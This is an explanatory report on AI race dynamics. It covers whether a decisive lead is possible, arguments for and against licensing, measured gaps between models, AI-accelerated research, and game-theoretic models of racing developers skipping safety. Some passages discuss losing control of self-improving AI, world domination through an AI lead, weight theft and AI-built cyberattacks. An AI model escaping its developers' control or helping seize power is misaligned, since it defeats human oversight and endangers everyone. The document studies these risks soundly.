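# Winner-takes-all dynamics in an AI race and the survival of regulation

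## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable AI before their rivals do. One argument that such a race undermines regulation assumes that the first actor to build much more capable AI gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. Safety rules take time and money to follow, so a developer who ignores them is more likely to finish first. Developers who follow the rules can foresee this, which gives them a reason to stop complying. On this view, either the rules collapse, or they survive and the least scrupulous developer gets the technology first.

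The worry predates today's AI companies. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should not try to regulate the development of general AI, partly because nations might race one another to build it. The same premise can also support regulation, because if rules fail when some competitors escape them, one remedy is a common rule that binds every competitor at once. *Regulation and AI Risk* itself states that AI regulation would have to be global to succeed.

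### The terms

The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, together with the developers who build it. Policy researchers sometimes use the word differently. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes state-of-the-art models from models above some level of danger, and notes that the dangerous group would in time include systems far behind the leaders. The race argument depends on the first meaning, because a race is about who is ahead, but proposals for regulation often use the second.

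Frontier developers need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that creating the most advanced models of that year cost tens of millions of dollars and that running one cost vastly less. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the owner of a closed model can publish its weights at any time but cannot make the model closed again afterwards.

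A contest is winner-takes-all when nearly all the reward goes to whoever finishes first, however small the margin. Winning does not necessarily bring a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals whether or not they resist. For example, a company could win almost an entire market by finishing weeks ahead and still dominate nobody outside it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on collective behaviour, describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most" and notes that formal models of it have largely assumed winner-takes-all.

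The last distinction is between regulating the use of a model, for instance in medicine, and regulating its development, meaning the training itself. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, wanted to regulate both. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and enforcement that could extend to requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one. They included training because someone can steal or leak a model before its release, and a developer can make serious use of a model internally without ever releasing it. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

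The race argument applies most directly to rules on development, because these can slow a developer trying to reach the frontier. A safety check on hospital software, by contrast, doesn't delay training runs. Much of the dispute has also been about rules that governments might adopt. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

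### Howard's case against licensing

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published a long reply to the licensing proposal. He had seen the white paper before its release, and one of its authors helped him strengthen his criticism.

Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can get it only by keeping people away from the model and letting them use a narrow service built on top, as the public used GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The service is much less useful than the model, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model on new data, study its internal workings and apply it to anything. Licensing therefore creates a gap in power between the people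 inside a few organisations and everyone else.

How much the gap matters depends on how far AI progresses, and Howard considered two cases. If progress levels off, licensing is at worst unnecessary, and established firms may get the regulator to serve their own interests. He thought society could live with that. If AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history, everyone who cares about money or power will need full access to it. Advocates of licensing have this second case in mind, but it is also the case where Howard expected licensing to backfire.

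Howard then described how people will compete for access to AI models. Some will steal the weights, which are only numbers and trivially easy to copy, by blackmailing, bribing or deceiving staff. Others will get copies from friends on the inside or from darknet sites. Those with money will build their own models. Howard estimated that a model like GPT-4 costs around $100 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford. He added in a footnote that if the price rose beyond their means, theft would become the only way to compete. People who crave power but cannot get the weights will seek senior jobs at the companies that hold them, or in the government departments that decide who may have them.

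Howard thought limits on compute were equally hopeless, because volunteers could pool their computers over the internet, including gaming computers, which have the kind of chips used to train AI models. He cited early research on decentralised training, along with the precedents of Folding@home, which simulated proteins, and SETI@home, which searched for signals from space. These projects are good evidence that people would volunteer their computers, but only weak evidence that they could train a frontier model that way. Howard argued that a government would have to watch every personal computer to close this loophole.

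In Howard's account, frontier AI becomes centralised in a few companies or states because those with good models can use them to build better ones, by producing training data and improving the training process. Insiders therefore pull away from outsiders. Licensing adds a legal barrier, since a newcomer must ask permission before matching the state of the art. Howard foresaw a world of "haves" and "have-nots", with organised crime among the haves alongside governments and big companies. He expected it to end in violence, because he thought history showed no other way to undo such differences. He wanted to regulate use instead, through liability for those who do harm, disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protection for that infrastructure. He also wanted open models, so that defenders would have the same tools as attackers.

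Howard's claims that weights leak easily and that the rule leads to centralisation are in tension. If weights leak as easily as he says, anyone who knows where to look will soon have them, and only the law-abiding will be left out. That would be perverse, but it would hardly be centralisation. Both claims can hold only if copying is easy enough to defeat the rule and the leaders improve so quickly that last year's stolen copy is of little use. Howard's feedback loop supplies the second condition, so his case depends on it more than he acknowledges.

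He was also a little hard on his opponents when he said they had failed to address the access gap. Anderljung and colleagues listed centralisation of power among the possible harms of their scheme, and suggested countering it with public support for wide access to low-risk systems and powers against abuse of market dominance. But they gave it only one short paragraph and did not connect it to theft.

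### The regulator that loses its power

In Howard's account, the people who cause harm are mostly inside the country that makes the rule, but in a story that circulated on LessWrong in the same weeks, the trouble comes from abroad. The story is the third of four very short fictions in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In it, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone on Earth frightens the United States into passing drastic laws. The government shuts down Anthropic, OpenAI and the other laboratories and forbids anyone to link more than a handful of advanced AI chips.

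Research continues in China, India and elsewhere. American researchers leave for India and Australia, which the United States cannot pressure because it needs both countries against China. New technologies appear abroad at a growing rate, and the United States declines faster because it has banned the most transformative technology of the decade. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the research is more scattered and takes place in the countries least concerned with safety. The safety research that Americans did on low-powered systems in the meantime turns out to be useless.

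A state's ability to make others follow its rules depends partly on its economic and technical weight, so a rule that gives up that weight undermines its own enforcement. The author calls the stories archetypes rather than predictions and says that some of them exclude one another. The fourth story does point the other way, with licensing leaving three American corporations making more than half of everything the country manufactures. The third story also depends on a near-total ban. Anderljung and colleagues worried that milder rules would drive companies abroad, and suggested regulating which models people in a jurisdiction may use, since a company that moves away still wants those customers. That would give a government some leverage over companies but very little over a foreign state.

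### Four kinds of unregulated actor

An unregulated actor is a developer who is outside the rules, exempt from them, or breaking them. These developers are in very different positions, and the race argument changes with each.

The first kind of rival operates under looser law and breaks no rules. Most American speeches on the subject describe this kind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes such reasoning but finds a similar logic in Beijing. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, thinks this lenience may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Domestic enforcement is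 useless against such a rival. The problem is unilateral restraint, meaning precautions that one side takes while the other is free not to. The only legal remedy is an agreement with the rival.

A domestic rule-breaker, by contrast, is within reach of inspectors and courts. The 2023 forum post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off new and more dangerous models as slight improvements on old ones to avoid costly re-certification, and compares this to Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX. The temptation to do this depends on the cost of compliance, the chance of detection, and the size of the penalty. A company that cheats this way gains only the time that compliance would have taken.

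Someone who steals or copies a model does not need to be ahead in the race. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. A month later a Stanford team spent less than $600 training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues, who report both cases, note that later research found such copies weaker than the original. Frequent theft would weaken the race argument in one respect, because thieves get what the leader has already built, which shortens the leader's lead and makes a decisive advantage harder to keep. But theft and copying also destroy the regulator's control over who has the technology.

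The fourth kind is a state project exempt from its own country's rules. *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Negotiators added this wording in the final stages, according to an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, which warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. In the United States, the Department of War (2026) told its staff in January to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. It also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum is about adopting commercial models quickly, so it is not evidence of a secret frontier project, but it does show a government exempting itself in the name of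 a race. Neither police work nor a treaty that covers only companies would reach such a project. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on how people get round rules, describes a parallel in arms control, where North Korea and Iran designed parts for long-range missiles inside civilian space programmes.

### The five links

With the actors separated, the argument comes apart into five claims. Each can fail while the others stand.

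1. A lead is decisive. The first to arrive can stop others from catching up, or dominate them before they do. This fails if rivals match each advance within months.
2. Obeying costs speed. This fails if compliance is cheap beside the cost of training, or if clear rules help developers by removing uncertainty about what the law will allow.
3. Evaders can get the inputs, whether compute and skilled staff or a copy of someone else's weights. This fails if governments can keep track of chips and companies can protect their models, although a large state with its own industry might not care.
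4. The obedient respond by dropping their rules. This fails if they have a better option, such as pursuing the evaders or bargaining for a common rule, or if they fear an accident more than second place.
5. The result is centralisation or conflict. This fails if many actors end up with comparable systems and find ways to live beside one another.

Abiri divides the case for deregulation differently, into three premises, and rejects them all. The first two, that a lead lasts and that removing rules produces speed, correspond to the first and second links. The third, which the five links take for granted, is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. The winner may gain nothing worthwhile if it cannot control the system it has built, or if its haste has made the means to produce biological weapons widely available.

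The two texts from 2023 make little use of the fourth link, the idea that those who obey the rules will eventually abandon them. In Howard's essay the licensed companies keep their licences and prosper, and in the forum story the United States keeps its ban and declines. The idea comes mainly from the politics of national rivalry. Unlike the rest of the chain, it can come true through belief alone, because a government convinced that a lead is decisive and that its rival is unrestrained will loosen its own rules even if it is wrong on both counts.

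## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country can have the best models, the richest AI companies and the strongest army and still lack a decisive advantage if other countries can refuse its demands and survive.

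Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use Bostrom's definition to ask how big a decisive lead would have to be. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The two philosophers picture progress towards AGI and beyond as numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner power over everyone else, including a rival just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too continuous for one level to matter that much, and that the leader might have to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15.

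The duration of a lead matters as well as its size, because the leader needs time to turn a better model into power over others. The time needed depends on how the leader tries to gain that power.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first route is the feedback loop that Howard feared, in which developers with good models use them to build better ones. A small lead then grows without the leader attacking anyone. When the loop runs fast and far, it is usually called an intelligence explosion.

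The loop produces a large lead only if AI gets better at research at least as fast as research gets harder. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors, doubt that this condition holds. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, they point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that AI performance has risen roughly with the logarithm of the resources used, so each equal improvement requires a multiple of the resources needed for the last. They expect the loop to run into shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where American laboratories may be at a disadvantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, arguing that better algorithms might keep coming without more data or chips, in which case large leads could open quickly.

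A lead would be decisive only if the leader also kept control of its own AI systems, and people are more likely to lose control when those systems are rapidly building their successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this as a further reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would let one state dominate the world. They are right that losing control could deprive the leading state of its advantage. But it would not protect the states that had fallen behind, so the risk is more a reason not to race than evidence that a lead is harmless.

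How long a lead must last on this route depends on how long the loop takes to finish. A two-month lead would be plenty if the loop took a few weeks, but nearly worthless if it took five years.

### An economy that outgrows the rest

A country might also come to dominate by growing, without fighting or sabotaging anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls his conclusions tentative.

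In recent history growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate stay the same size relative to each other. Davidson expects growth rates to rise as economies grow once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. In his simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant, so a larger economy reaches very fast growth sooner. If k is 1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, then by t = 0.4 the larger has 10 and the smaller about 1.7, and a lead of two to one has become six to one.

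Trade complicates this picture. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The arithmetic works if one multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output, now about 1 to 3, by eight.) Alternatively, the United States could act with its allies, since together they already produce more than half of world output.

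No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for chips alone runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its current level. He doesn't think this would stop a determined leader, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also use the threat of ending trade to obtain favourable terms.

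Davidson takes the copying of technology much more seriously. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block such sales, perhaps by a bloc that extended today's export controls on chips or by a small group that had seized power. He leaves open whether even that would be enough.

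A temporary economic lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system. If it couldn't, claiming these resources would only preserve the dominance it already had.

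The economic route needs a longer lead than the research route because it requires building factories. In Davidson's calculation, a single company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the company's machines could copy themselves every month, it would own $512 trillion worth after nine months. Davidson thinks such fast growth is unlikely immediately after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year. He later added that it becomes more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. With one doubling a year, the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything.

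### Weapons and cyberattacks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would allow projects linked to the Communist Party to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States should keep pace with China but thinks Amodei has left out most of the steps between a lead in AI and military dominance. Using drones requires minerals, components, a factory and a trained unit, and a country doesn't gain any of these when its AI scores higher on a test. A country can also lead in one field and trail in another, so China might have the stronger robotics industry while the United States has the better military software. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be serious, for instance if China could attack American weapons with software that American systems could neither detect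 nor stop.

Research on earlier general-purpose technologies supports his caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. If military strength still depends on large numbers of the most important weapons, slow progress in robotics will delay states in turning software into military power.

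Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead even harder to achieve, because a state cannot dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways AI might remove that ability. It could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, so that the leader could destroy them in one strike, or it could enable a missile defence that stops every warhead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat both, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers largely cannot reach them. The leader would also need almost complete success, since a defence that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would still let ten through.

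Sensors and interceptors on that scale would probably take years to build, and rivals could watch much of the work. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that governments would do so over AI, since many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and two nuclear powers are developing it. They think the danger would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage in that situation, and possibly missile strikes on data centres. A state that wants a decisive lead must therefore either hide its progress or be able to defend it before the lead becomes decisive.

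A cyber breakthrough would need no new factories, and its owner could use it the same day. Cyber capability can also jump suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases that the British government's AI Security Institute had observed, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a cyberattack loses much of its value once the victim repairs the flaw it exploits, and defenders with a similar model can look for flaws too. To dominate a rival, the leader would have to do lasting damage before either happened.

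Followers can also do a good deal of harm, even to the country with the best model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security patches that had not yet reached users.

### Why leads tend to shrink

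Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning an AI race because they see no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when somebody landed there, but they expect AI rivals to keep accumulating capabilities. They argue that the only way to win a military race for good would be to use a temporary lead to disable the other side permanently, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They want politicians who mean this by "winning" to say so.

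That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is impossible. Bostrom's definition requires only that the leader be able to dominate the world, whether or not it is willing to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, treat gaining a decisive advantage as winning the race. They say that if no such advantage is available, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can catch up in time and the winner cannot dominate all of them together.

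Arbel and Tokson are more persuasive on how fast knowledge spreads. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and revealed little about how it had built the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so its competitors knew where to put their effort. Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, a method called distillation, or steal the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only level five would stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority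 operation.

Not every technology spreads like this. Arbel and Tokson name two in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades: stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Both depend on industrial capacity and on skills that engineers learn by doing and cannot easily write down. AI knowledge spreads more easily, but making the chips that AI runs on requires the same kind of capacity and skills. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A thief who copies a model gets none of the chips, and with a seventh of the compute can run only about a seventh as many copies. A lead in compute may therefore last longer than a lead in ideas, and a lead in compute matters most if AI systems do the research.

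Commercial leads look even weaker. A product has network effects when each new user makes it more useful to the others, as with telephones, and markets for such products tend to have a single winner. Arbel and Tokson find few of these effects in AI. Many customers treat models as interchangeable and switch when another is cheaper or more convenient. They also care about speed and reliability as well as intelligence. This gives Chinese companies an opening, because a shortage of chips has pushed them to make efficient models. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could still build a lasting position.

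### How far behind the followers are

Most public measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer as a service without releasing the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases don't show a steady trend. The lag at launch was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

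Raschka's index measures general ability, and on a similar index Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. In October, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had found the previous version, GLM-5.2, to be about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer, multi-step exercises. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months, so followers appear to be catching up. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

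The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months and calls the lag remarkably stable, given how much less money the open laboratories have.

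The leading closed developers are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, the same newsletter reported a new record by Claude Fable 5.2. On these figures, no company is close to a decisive advantage, and the lead changes too often for any of them to rely on it.

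### What a few months are worth

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader on the same path, and each model is measured by how much research it can do in a day. If that amount doubles every year, the leader is ahead by 19%. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight, and if it doubles every week, by a factor of about 8,000. If progress then levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau three months later and the advantage disappears, unless the leader has done something irreversible in the meantime.

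The best public evidence on acceleration comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

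METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In a July note, METR (2026) had already analyzed an eightfold rise, since 2021–2024, in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day. This did not mean they were doing eight times as much research, since research is more than coding. But if the new code was as good as the old, standard economic models implied that each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

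So the feedback loop has probably begun. At twice the old pace, a rival three months behind has to make up what used to be six months of progress. That is a real change, but it is far short of a monthly doubling, and one increase in speed doesn't show that the speed will keep increasing. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is leaving its rivals behind. When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference, neither of which implies a widening lead: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

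All the measured gaps cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters most on the research route, where a model can speed up its developer's work whether or not the developer sells access to it. If a company kept its best model private, competitors would have no outputs to copy and could not learn from the model that a new method works, as DeepSeek did from o1. The public gap could then stay at three months while the real one grew. Followers can have unreleased models too, so the measured gap may be too small or too large.

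Secrecy also limits what outside evaluators can report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently agrees with Arbel and Tokson that knowledge leaks, and is trying to prevent this.

Doubts that a lead would be decisive weaken the incentive to race, but perhaps not enough to prevent a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a game in which two states each choose whether to race. At first a state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back, so racing is always the better choice. They then reduce the value of a race between both states to 1, because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because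 neither state gains by breaking it. But racing still does as well as restraint if the other state holds back and better if the other state races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. For such a state to hold back, racing alone would have to be worth less than mutual restraint, and governments would have to believe that it was.

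## Why does a winner-takes-all prize reward skipping safety work?

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, a state can only race or hold back. A developer in a real race also decides how careful to be, and can skip a few tests without giving up on safety altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision mathematically, and much of the later theory of AI races extends or corrects that model.

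### Caution as a handicap

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c (its talent, money and equipment), and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Taking every precaution therefore lowers a team's score by one point. The safety level is also the probability that the finished AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish their AIs.

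Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that at e = 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

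Enmity (e) can be high because of the prize alone, even if the companies don't hate each other. If the winner takes the whole market and the loser goes bankrupt, each company has a strong commercial reason to dread the other's success, but e is low if the loser can still run a good business. In this model, a contest is more winner-takes-all the closer e is to 1.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − D. The follower has two options:

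- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D, since that is now the chance that its own AI works.

A rival gains by overtaking the leader when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader whose safety level is above D/e will therefore lose the race, while one below D/e takes on extra risk that it didn't need to win. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1.

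If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.4 and the same lead, it chooses 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. The follower gains nothing by overtaking in the second case, because letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to it, and it would have to cut its own safety level to 0.45 to overtake.

The more capable team always wins this version of the race, and the follower never profits from being reckless. This differs from the usual argument, in which the least scrupulous developer wins. Here, the leader becomes less careful because the follower could be reckless, provided no rule prevents the leader from responding this way.

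The size of the lead matters as much as the enmity. If the teams are level (D = 0), any enmity makes both drop every precaution, and disaster is certain. This result would be alarming in an industry where the leading AI systems tie on general indexes and new records arrive within weeks, but it also suggests that something in the model is too extreme.

Bova and colleagues used the same formula to study the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose e = 1, the companies promise to donate half the prize, and each values a donated prize 60% as much as one it keeps. The winner's success is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0. The loser gets 37.5% of what the winner gets, which has the same effect as lowering e to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster falls from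 70% to 52%. Bova and colleagues concede that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise, so the promise is hardest to enforce if winning brings a decisive advantage, the case that worries people most.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can be more dangerous when competitors know where they stand, even though this knowledge might keep them from wasting effort on imaginary threats. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compared three situations.

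If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level. With two teams, a small cut in safety of size x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by x/2, because the extra risk applies only if the team wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(2e).

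If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e). Strong teams choose more safety, so the winner takes a large risk only when both teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses D/e, and the risk is high whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are very strong. When µ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas.

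| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, the more the teams know, the more dangerous the race is. In the second, where enmity is lower and the teams have little spare capability, the race is safer when they can see each other's capabilities than when each has to guess the other's. Both races would be safest if no team knew anything, but frontier developers can hardly avoid learning how good their own models are.

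Secrecy can also interfere with building trust, and so make agreements between teams harder to reach, an effect that Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote but leave out of their model. Anthropic may have reduced the pressure on its closest rivals when it withheld the evidence that METR had found most informative, but this also made it harder for those rivals to know whether they could slow down without losing the race.

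### How surely a small lead wins

The most extreme assumption in the original model is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each of two states still has a performance level equal to its capability minus its safety, but the better performer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where g is the gap between them. They call m the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. This is different from a decisive advantage, which concerns what the winner can do afterwards. With a gap of 0.3, the better performer wins 57% of the time if m = 1, 86% if m = 6, and more than 99% if m = 20.

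This means disaster is no longer certain between equally capable states. When two states know they are equal, the equations give each a safety level of 2/(m × e), or full safety if that is more than 1. With e = 1, both states are fully safe at m = 2, but the risk of disaster is 67% at m = 6 and 90% at m = 20. A state that skips precautions is certain to lose some safety and gains only a better chance of winning, which isn't worthwhile when luck largely decides the winner.

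Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. AI development involves some of both. Training a larger model with familiar methods gives fairly predictable results, which favours whoever has more compute. A new method can help a laboratory that was behind, as the transformer helped OpenAI overtake Google.

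The danger of knowing a rival's progress also depends on decisiveness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, open information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. The difference can be small. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the original formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

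They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state controls only part of the risk, so its own precautions benefit it less. Each state can end up choosing half the safety level it otherwise would if e = 1, neither state knows its capability, and the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. This version seems closer to AI, because a company in second place still trains and uses powerful models.

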